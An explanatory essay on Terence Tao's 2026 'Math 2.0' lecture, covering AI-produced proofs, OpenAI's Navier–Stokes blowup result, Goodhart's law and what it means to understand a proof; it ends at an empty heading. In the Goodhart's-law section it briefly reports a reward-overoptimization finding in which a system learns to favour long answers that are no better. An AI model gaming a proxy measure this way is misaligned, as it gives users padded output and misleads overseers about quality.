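# Terence Tao's "Math 2.0" lecture and the debate over what makes a proof valuable

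## The lecture and the events that led to it

On the evening of Friday, October 9, 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a public lecture titled "Math 2.0" at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena. He discussed what will happen to mathematics once artificial intelligence can prove new theorems in large numbers. He described how mathematicians could make good use of such systems in the future, and warned that AI development aimed only at solving problems is now harming mathematics.

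Tao, originally from Australia, is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* page lists number theory, combinatorics and partial differential equations among his research areas. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to a handful of mathematicians under forty. The medal is often compared to the Nobel Prize, including on an archived White House page about Tao. He is also open to using computers in mathematics, and Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* how Tao took up programs that check proofs.

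The American Institute of Mathematics, a research institute, hosted the lecture. Its public lecturer the year before was Kip Thorne, a Nobel laureate in physics. The talk was meant for the public, and tickets cost $25, or $5 for students.

Those listeners had bought tickets for a talk advertised as "Machine Assisted Proof". The American Institute of Mathematics' *Public Lecture* notice first scheduled it for May 22 and described it as a survey of how mathematicians have used computers, with some speculation about what comes next. It was then postponed to October. In his blog post *Math 2.0* (2026), published with the slides the morning after the lecture, Tao explained that he had planned the talk more than a year earlier and that recent events had changed it significantly, though the old title and abstract stayed on Caltech's website. According to his summary, the new version starts with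 "Math 1.0", his name for mathematics when proofs were hard to get. It then covers the present state, which he blames on an excessive emphasis on having AI solve open problems, and ends with "Math 2.0", in which AI tools would sustain the mathematical community and the understanding it produces.

In his slides for *Math 2.0* (2026), under the heading "Aligning goals with the long-term health of math", Tao argues that solving problems is only a proxy, a visible target that people pursue in place of the more valuable goal it is supposed to indicate. He says the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, but no longer is now that AI supplies them in abundance. "Further blind optimization of problem-solving alone," he warns, "is now actively harmful" in the long term.

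On the preceding slide, Tao points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that the stock of possible problems is infinite. So he was not claiming that machines had finished mathematics. The words "blind" and "alone" also limit his objection to the pursuit of one target by itself. It would not apply to an AI system that solved problems and also helped people understand the solutions.

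### What a proof is, and what a computer can check

A proof is an argument that establishes a mathematical statement beyond doubt from accepted starting points. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). Listing a billion primes would not prove this, because there might be no more after those. Euclid's argument works for any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so this number must have one that is not on the list, which means the list is incomplete. Starting from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, for instance, gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509, both primes that were not on the list.

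An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof or a counterexample. Whether there are infinitely many primes was an open problem until somebody found an argument like this one.

Euclid's argument is short enough to check by eye, but many modern proofs run to hundreds of pages, and referees miss errors. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language. The proof assistant that matters most here is Lean. A convenient formal version of Euclid's theorem is that for every whole number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. The proof multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes p to be the smallest prime factor of the result. If p were smaller than n, it would divide the product and therefore also the added 1, which is impossible.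 In Lean, each of those steps must follow from a definition or a fact that the software has already checked.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people cared about. If whoever typed the example forgot the word "prime" and asked only for a number p at least as large as n, Lean would accept a one-line proof (let p be n), but the certificate would be worthless. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes comparing the formal statement with the intended one as the crucial check that people must still do.

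Formalization used to be slow, too. According to the magazine Asterisk, formalizing a proof took mathematicians much longer than writing it on paper and produced a much longer text. AI systems have removed much of this extra work, so a machine-made proof can now come with a formal version that a computer can check.

### From the July congress to the Navier–Stokes result

The International Congress of Mathematicians, the four-yearly meeting where the Fields Medals are awarded, took place in Philadelphia in July 2026. AI was already unsettling people there. In the Simons Foundation video *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. In an episode recorded live at the congress, the hosts of Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* asked what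 mathematicians value about doing mathematics.

Over the summer, language models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, proved results across many areas of mathematics, often with accompanying Lean proofs. By early September, Tao was comparing good open problems to a mineral deposit that AI was using up, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (2026).

Then came the result that turned a professional worry into front-page news. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Write *u* for the velocity of the fluid at each point and moment, *p* for the pressure, *ν* for the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* for any force from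 outside, such as gravity or a propeller. Then

$$\partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u + \nabla p = \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

The first equation balances the acceleration of each bit of fluid against pressure, friction and the outside force. The second means that the fluid does not compress. The difficulty comes from the term $(u \cdot \nabla)u$, which represents the flow carrying itself along. It can squeeze motion into smaller and smaller regions, while the friction term $\nu\,\Delta u$ spreads the motion out again. If friction fails to counteract the squeezing, the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, and mathematicians call this a singularity, or blowup. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether they always stay smooth. Smithsonian Magazine presented this as a yes-or-no question, to be settled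 either by proving that the flow always stays smooth or by finding one case where it does not.

OpenAI's agents found such a case. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), a follow-up paper by specialists, gives the exact theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a force under which the fluid moves smoothly until time 1, then blows up at a single point and remains smooth everywhere else. The force is infinitely differentiable and equals zero outside a bounded region of space and time. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The motion is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks.

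Nearly all the difficulty is in keeping the force smooth. You can put any incompressible flow into the equation and read off the force that would produce it, so it is easy to write down a flow that blows up and a force that drives it. Ordinarily, though, that force also becomes infinite, which means you have only put the blowup in by hand. The agents had to find a flow for which the separate terms in the equation grow without bound but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a later paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a singular background flow, symmetric about an axis, with added oscillations that turn the singular part of the balance into a smooth force.

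The strategy owed a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations (the same equations without friction), but the force they got by adding the layers together was rough. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining obstacle was making that force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with AI models, did this for the Euler equations and posted their proof on September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement. A dispute over credit began immediately.

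OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. Using an internal model that OpenAI had not released, the researchers gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

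The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, which allow an outside force. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, most people who say "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without such a force. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The result does not change engineers' work, because a real fluid consists of molecules and the equations treat it as continuous. Plus Magazine also reassured its readers that planes are still safe to fly.

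### The month before the lecture

On September 11, three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a declaration on AI companies and mathematics. Tao posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so the premise of Tao's October warning at Caltech was at least four weeks old. He had also described a shift from scarcity to abundance before. According to an anonymous transcript of an earlier talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he compared mathematics with genetics, where cheap gene sequencing ended a long shortage of data.

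An advisory group's recommendations followed on September 29. On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results. Gonzalez (2026), in *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field*, reported the next day for the news site Semafor that the release had stunned mathematicians. Tao spoke three days after the release, which was closer to what he means by abundance than the Navier–Stokes result, where an enormous concentrated effort had solved one famous problem.

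### Answers to the lecture, and a debate already running

The direct responses to the lecture are the comments under Tao's October 10 post. Press reports from those days, including Semafor's, are about OpenAI's release. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported on Tao's argument itself when he repeated it at the university on November 16, at an event for his book *Six Math Essentials*. According to its story, *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026), he told the audience that AI is becoming very good at the part of mathematics that can be verified objectively, but that the way it does this "does not produce human understanding".

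Much of what reads like a reply to Tao came out before his lecture, a good deal of it as guest essays on his blog. On September 12, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether a certified answer that nobody can follow counts as a solution. Three days later, the mathematician Henry Cohn argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that mathematics exists for the sake of understanding. On September 18, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wrote that the idea of proofs as a proxy was a sentiment "echoing throughout the mathematics community". His *If math is more than proof* (2026) then asks what else the profession should reward. This is good evidence that Tao sharply stated a view many colleagues already held. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) reported a "host" of declarations and open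 letters by September 19.

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that he found the community's responses generally positive and encouraging. His essay appeared on October 5, the day before OpenAI's release, so he was not responding to that release or to the lecture.

Essays published after the lecture were not necessarily replies to it. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, published on October 18, starts from the general power of language models to generate proofs. Buckmaster's *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), published three days later, expands on a talk he had just given at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), published on November 1, the number theorist Frank Calegari calls for changes in how mathematicians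 hire, publish and train students, and he calls the October 6 release a watershed.

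## Tao's argument that solving problems has become a bad measure

Tao based his warning at Caltech on a series of claims about how mathematics used to work, why AI companies became interested in it, and what has changed since. You can accept the early claims and still reject the last one.

### From scarce proofs to plentiful ones

Tao begins by noting that solving an open problem and proving the solution correct used to be difficult and rare, and often took a great deal of expertise. Mathematicians built their institutions, incentives and stated aims around that fact. The slides don't give specifics, but in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of his July congress talk, Tao (2026) names journals, rules about who proved something first, hiring and promotion criteria, and prizes. A hiring committee could treat a new theorem as evidence that the candidate understood something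 deeply, because the candidate could hardly have proved it otherwise.

Even before AI arrived, mathematicians were producing papers faster than anyone could absorb them, as Weinreich (2026) points out in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in the field. Many good papers have no citations at all, and editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. Tao concedes most of this in his August essay, saying that the growth of the literature and the strain on refereeing are older than modern AI. So although proofs were scarce compared with the problems people wanted solved, there were already plenty for the people available to read them. The premise still holds, since committees did hire and promote on the strength of proofs, but even then people did not understand everything they published.

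Tao also explains why AI companies took up mathematics early. Mathematicians may disagree about which questions are interesting, he says, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof, and a computer can check one mechanically. Producing a proof requires no laboratory or data from the physical world, and a huge amount of the relevant literature is already digital. A company can therefore have a model attempt a problem many times, use software to reject the failures, and train the model on the successes. Theories in astronomy can't be checked so quickly. According to the notes to *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Tao, a better theory can make worse predictions at first, as Copernicus's did, and confirming it can take decades or even millennia.

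The models also struggle to learn the parts of mathematics that are hard to check. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, observe that software cannot easily verify the motivation for a result or the trial and error behind it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, is therefore harder to apply to them. Training data is also scarce, because mathematicians publish the proof that worked and rarely describe how they found it.

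Weinreich gives less flattering reasons for the companies' choice. Mathematics is reputed to be so hard that a machine that can do it looks omnipotent. Theorems have no immediate cash value, so a company loses nothing by publishing them. The companies also already employed mathematicians, who knew which results would impress their colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Avigad adds that people in industry see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. These reasons fill a gap in Tao's account. Checkability explains why companies can train models on mathematics, but plenty of checkable work, such as formalizing old papers, would never make front-page news. Prestige better explains why the companies chose famous open problems.

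Tao concludes from these premises that "we are now entering an era of proof abundance". Anyone with enough computing power and access to a leading model can solve many problems that used to look difficult, increasingly often without special expertise. Some of the best controlled evidence comes from First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never put online. Its second batch used models available in late May. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, expert referees passed a solution from at least one of four AI systems. Computing costs were tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. By October 5, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

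Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Tao himself complained in August that companies announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Weinreich objects that First Proof took money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose systems it was grading. OpenAI's October 6 release then made it hard to doubt that machines can prove large numbers of new theorems, but the theorems were spread unevenly across mathematics. Calegari says that the release made "barely a dent" on the general problems at the center of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He adds that even a complete solution of that program would not have solved number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

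Tao can accept this too. His argument depends on proofs arriving faster than people can absorb them, which will happen with hundreds of results in one day even if there is no progress on the hardest problems.

### What solving problems used to stand for

The slides mention only "more valuable long-term goals", but the August essay lists some. They include developing theories and techniques, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training the next generation, adding to a shared body of knowledge and making things of lasting beauty. Tao argues that these goals used to advance together. Somebody working on a hard problem might invent a technique. A community would form around it, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and eventually someone would find an application. As long as this kept happening, the number of solved problems was a tolerable measure of progress toward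 the other goals.

Tao states the goal of problem-solving and repeatedly revises it to find what the number of solved problems leaves out. His first version, "Solve as many unsolved problems as possible," rewards wrong proofs, which mathematicians with public email addresses often receive. So he adds that somebody must verify the proofs. AI and proof assistants have made this much faster, but nobody may understand a long verified proof, including the person who prompted the model. By August, an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it.

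The third version of the goal therefore adds clear communication. Tao thinks machines will get better at this, though he also worries about proofs that are too slick. When people write proofs, they tend to reveal the hard parts through an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph they have plainly rewritten several times. Readers learn from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, writing frustrated notes on it, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

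Digestion follows communication, as other mathematicians accept a result and build it into their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. According to the Simons Foundation's report of the congress talk, he said that engineers and physicists will not search the latest journals, and that much of AI's success in mathematics is due to centuries of textbooks.

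All five stages come after somebody has found a problem to work on. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (August 2026) objects that this leaves out an earlier creative step. In 1936 Alan Turing noticed that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object, and proving, checking and textbook-writing don't account for that step. Tao partly answers the objection in his essay, where he treats problem-solving as a case study and says that theory-building needs its own analysis. The objection also supports his conclusion, because it identifies another part of mathematical progress that solving problems doesn't capture.

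Weinreich disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that mathematicians value solving problems more than they value the solutions or the digestion that follows. Departments invite people to speak about whatever they proved last, however minor, and graduate students may work on what they like as long as the papers are good. On this view, a paper shows that somebody practiced the art and came to understand a piece of mathematics completely. Being paid to digest machine-made proofs would then be a poor substitute, especially if machines do the digesting. Weinreich's example is the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Tao posted a "digestion" of it on his blog and disclosed that it reported AI-generated thoughts.

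Tao and Weinreich agree that proofs are no longer a reliable proxy now that machines can produce them, but they disagree about what proofs were a proxy for. That disagreement matters a good deal in deciding how to repair the measure.

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at Tao's university, gives more reason to doubt that solving problems has become a bad measure. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), Sahai writes that the AI systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond impressive calculation. If the proofs contain ideas, solving problems still produces something worth understanding. Cohn allows that machine-made solutions may contain novel and important ideas, but says that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. An idea nobody has read has not yet advanced anyone's understanding. Sahai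 also expects that all mathematicians will soon know what it feels like to be unable to keep up, which is close to Tao's point.

### Goodhart's law

Tao's general explanation for the failure is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. Tao quotes the version Marilyn Strathern popularized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

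This can happen in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, adopts the four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. If you draft basketball players by height alone, you get tall players, but not always good ones. Mathematics has always had this problem, since some difficult theorems teach people very little.

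In extremal Goodhart, optimizing a measure pushes you outside the range where it correlated with the goal. Over the centuries when people wrote proofs at a human pace, mathematicians learned that solved problems and understanding go together, but that experience may not apply to a world with a thousand times as many proofs.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that changing one may then not affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a system that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

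The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves somebody deliberately gaming the measure.

Causal Goodhart fits Tao's argument best. Three years of work on a problem usually gave a person both a proof and an understanding of the subject. A machine can supply the proof without anybody doing that work. Tao made nearly the same point at the congress when he said that letting outcomes speak for themselves worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". Extremal Goodhart describes the same change as a correlation that held when proofs were scarce and fails when they are abundant.

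Tao's own reasons for thinking AI is especially prone to the law seem closer to the adversarial kind. He says that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, and that the industry has a financial incentive to produce achievements it can quote. The first reason is now weaker, at least for correctness, because a proof that merely looks right will not pass Lean. It still applies to the written explanation, which has no comparable checker, and the financial incentive remains even if every theorem is true.

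None of these mechanisms guarantees that pursuing the proxy does damage. A basketball team that drafts by height will probably still beat one that drafts at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies when things get worse than that, using a very simple model:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Here *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that selecting for a high *M* still tends to select for a high *G*, and the paper finds only a very weak Goodhart's law. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of *G*, very large discrepancies are common enough to account for most of the highest values of *M*. Among those values, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G*, which the paper calls a strong Goodhart's law.

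The model describes picking from a fixed pool of candidates, so it cannot establish what happens to a profession over several years. It does show that a measure that works well over most of its range can mislead at the top, depending on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Tao's argument likewise depends on what happens to proofs that nobody digests.

### When a weaker measure becomes a harmful one

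Sanderson claims only that proofs are worth less as a proxy for understanding once machines can generate them without it. Tao made a stronger claim at Caltech, but with important qualifications.

"Blind" means pursuing solved problems without checking whether the long-term goals are still advancing. "Alone" refers to development that leaves explanation, attribution and training to others. "Now" limits the claim to current conditions, since the same pursuit was useful in 1990 and could become useful again if people and machines got much better at digestion. "Actively harmful" is the strongest part. It means that the extra results do more than waste electricity and leave mathematics worse off than if nobody had produced them.

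Tao's argument is most troubling when AI proofs are all correct, because mathematicians could throw away wrong ones. He does not say that AI proofs are wrong, and he does not want to keep AI out of mathematics, since his Math 2.0 depends on it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much "actively harmful" adds. Suppose mathematicians can digest 120 new results a year. Before AI they produce 100 and digest them all. With AI the number of solved problems rises to 1,000. Mathematicians now digest 120, which is 20 more than before, and the other 880 pile up. If a digested result is worth *a* and an undigested one costs *c*, the yearly change is

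$$20a - 880c.$$

If undigested results do no harm, mathematics still gains 20*a*. The count of solved problems has become a terrible measure, since a tenfold rise in the count brings only a fifth more usable mathematics, but nobody is worse off. There are so many undigested results that the gain turns into a loss once the harm from each, *c*, exceeds 20/880 of *a*, or about 2.3%.

Tao's sentence also begins with the word "further", which makes his claim even easier to support. Once mathematicians are digesting all they can, the 1,001st result adds *c* to the total burden without increasing how much they digest. The next thousand results would then do harm if *c* is above zero, even if the first thousand were worth having.

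The answer depends heavily on how many results people can digest, which AI could raise or lower. The table uses the same hypothetical rise from 100 to 1,000 solved problems and varies only the number digested afterwards.

| Results digested per year after the rise | Yearly change | When the change is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10*a* − 910*c* | Always, even if *c* is zero |
| 120 | 20*a* − 880*c* | When *c* is above about 2.3% of *a* |
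| 500 | 400*a* − 500*c* | When *c* is above 80% of *a* |

If AI tools helped people digest 500 results a year, Tao's warning would be justified only if the backlog of undigested results did very great harm. If discouraged mathematicians left and the number digested fell to 90, the warning would hold even if the backlog did no harm.

The example understates the value of AI in some ways. It treats all results as equally valuable, but people with 1,000 to choose from would presumably digest the best ones. If the 120 they chose were worth 2*a* each on average, the break-even value of *c* would rise to about 16% of *a*. The example also gives an undigested answer no value. Anyone who thinks a correct answer is useful even if nobody understands the proof would subtract that value from *c*, which might make *c* negative and the undigested answer a net benefit.

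### What the costs might be

The most direct burden is reading the solutions. Cohn says going carefully through a machine-made solution can be "an exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming process", and that the person who does it gets less credit than whoever made the discovery. A mathematician who would happily have spent two years on an open problem may see little point in spending a year tidying up the answer. Tao expects even correct, well-written AI papers to overwhelm referees, who are volunteers. These burdens grow with the number of undigested results, as *c* does in the example.

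Klowden and Tao worry that a flood of papers that are correct and new but give nobody any intuition could stigmatize even careful uses of AI. Mathematicians would then lose some of its benefits.

Other proposed harms come from changes in people's behavior and may not depend much on how many papers accumulate. In a passage Willison quotes, Tao observes that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first. Researchers may stop sharing promising directions in response, which would reverse centuries of open science. Tao also thinks companies are using up the good problems.

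In *What should we tell our students?*, published the day before the lecture, Lozano-Robledo (2026) quotes an undergraduate who once wanted an academic career in mathematics and is now "at an utter loss". He has received other messages like it, and he advises students to keep calm and carry on studying. Maggi describes a possible "dark age" in which scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science declines. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) sees a threat to the human infrastructure for understanding mathematics, but not to mathematical truth, which "simply exists" whatever machines do.

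Losses like these belong in the top row of the table. People who leave mathematics, or never enter it, digest nothing, and their absence could do more harm than any number of unread papers. Nobody has measured that harm. Lozano-Robledo's letters are anecdotes, and Tao presented secrecy only as something the incentives may now encourage. Even if the invented figure of 120 were right, we would not know whether *c* is above or below 2.3% of *a*.

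Some of the harm is also within mathematicians' control. Cohn expects the norms about credit to change, perhaps quickly, and if departments rewarded people for explaining machine-made proofs, more people would do it. Calegari argues that mathematicians should put their effort into hiring, publishing and training, because they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies. This is a good objection to treating the harm as a property of AI. Tao largely accepts it, since he has been asking colleagues to give more prestige to digestion. His "now" refers to the period before they do so, when companies produce proofs at the new speed but universities still reward people under the old rules.

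### How Tao's view developed

In March 2026 Tao had a milder worry. His paper with Tanya Klowden, whose background is in the study of art, calls AI a natural evolution of human tools and favors using it as long as its development stays centered on people. They describe how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before checking the steps. A good proof makes clear which parts are crucial and which are routine. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI trained only on formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but give far less insight than expected.

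They also explain why solving problems was a more reliable measure when proofs were scarce. A rigorous proof took painstaking effort, so people naturally worked on questions their community found interesting and seldom had to ask what "interesting" meant. When proofs are easy to produce, the effort required no longer filters out uninteresting questions.

Much of the paper's description of AI was out of date within six months. The paper described deep conjectures as out of reach for a fully autonomous system and estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. In September, OpenAI's models found and formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in under a week.

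Tao also discussed how AI could help with the "long tail" of mathematical problems with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, according to OpenAI's summary of their March 4 conversation. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as The Decoder reported, Tao said that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, but that this "doesn't create abundance by itself". He thought verification was the new bottleneck.

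By the July congress, Tao now saw the bottleneck as explaining and using proofs, because AI had become fairly good at producing and checking them. His August essay calls the result "proof indigestion". He still framed the argument conditionally, asking readers to suppose that AI would reasonably soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and stressing that he was not asking them to believe it. Excessive optimization, he argued, "may cause" the goals of mathematics to diverge. He compared the moment to the crisis over the foundations of mathematics between about 1900 and 1930, which left the subject with better foundations, and he expected mathematicians to emerge stronger from this one too.

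In September, Tao dropped the conditions from his argument. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) returned on the social network Mastodon to his warning that AI was using up the good open problems. This harm differs from indigestion because better explanations would not bring the problems back. The declaration that Tao signed three days later calls the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark "detrimental" to the science and its community. At Caltech he likewise treated the problem as current, speaking of a proxy that "has become misaligned".

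Tao's long-term outlook changed less than his account of the present. When he presented Math 2.0 at Harvard in November, Harvard FAS quoted him in the headline of its report as calling the future "quite bright".

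## The view that a proof is valuable for the understanding it gives

Many of Tao's colleagues say that solved problems were a proxy for understanding, and they often cite William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) complained that anyone who asks how mathematicians prove theorems has already assumed that progress consists of proving them. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He wrote that they have no quota of theorems to fill, and that they succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

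Thurston describes people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that they didn't really want the printout. He also lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, among them the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object and what you see under a stronger and stronger microscope. All seven describe the same thing, and the differences between them start to vanish once they are defined formally. Thurston nevertheless remembered spending a good deal of effort on absorbing each one and reconciling it with the others, which a correct definition doesn't do for you.

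Thurston also thought that mathematical knowledge is mostly in people's heads, with papers as support. One specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, using sketches and gestures. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture and 15 or 20 pages in print, which colleagues need hours or days to read. As a graduate student, he was suspicious when people relied on results that had no written source, but he found that somebody could explain them if he asked.

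Thurston had a stake in this argument. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article warning against speculative mathematics that used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes this context as often forgotten. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician "of extraordinary power" should be careful about inferring other people's needs from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, later contrasted Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe the subject very differently. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Thurston valued than of what the whole profession values.

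Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, reached a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could immediately answer "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement typed into it. (Alan Turing's work in the 1930s rules out such a machine.) If people proved theorems only to find out what is true, they could stop proving and make conjectures for the machine to settle. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics. In a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) quote in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, he says the essence of mathematics is "inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts for solving problems". People invent these while looking for proofs.

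Mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, as Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, because a second proof may remove an unnecessary assumption or connect two fields. This practice supports the view that a proof is valuable for the understanding it gives, since mathematicians would have little reason to look for second proofs if all that mattered was whether a theorem is true.

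Enayat also notes that today's AI systems do more than PYTHIAGORA, since they supply proofs too. This answers half of Rav's worry, because a machine-made proof can contain new methods that readers can adopt. But Rav thought people develop their concepts while searching for a proof, and here the machine has done the searching, with perhaps nobody to ask how the idea came about.

### What people mean by understanding a proof

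People use the word "understanding" for several different abilities. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that separates them nicely. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always works, because

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

You can check this by multiplying out both sides. You will then have followed every step of a complete proof, but you probably won't know where the right-hand side came from. Henri Poincaré observed over a century ago that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

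Avigad's second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image, *a* − *bi*, gives *a*² + *b*², called the number's norm. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, which explains why multiplying two sums of two squares gives another sum of two squares. The mysterious right-hand side is the norm of (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*).

You can also reuse the method. If you replace *i* with the square root of −2, the norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², so the product of two numbers of that form must also have that form. Somebody who had only multiplied out the brackets would have had to guess this. For instance, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2·4².

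Finally, the second proof suggests what to ask next, such as whether the rule holds for three squares. It doesn't, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²) but 15 isn't. It does hold for four squares, because another number system, the quaternions, has a suitable norm. Knowing what to ask is probably the hardest of these abilities to test or teach. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that one of his own theorems was straightforward to state and prove, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should exist.

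When Lean accepts a proof, people can be confident of the conclusion without following each step. They still have to learn why it holds, how to reuse the method and what to ask next. A company's claim that its proof is certain and its critics' complaint that nobody understands it could therefore both be true.

### The four-color theorem as a test case

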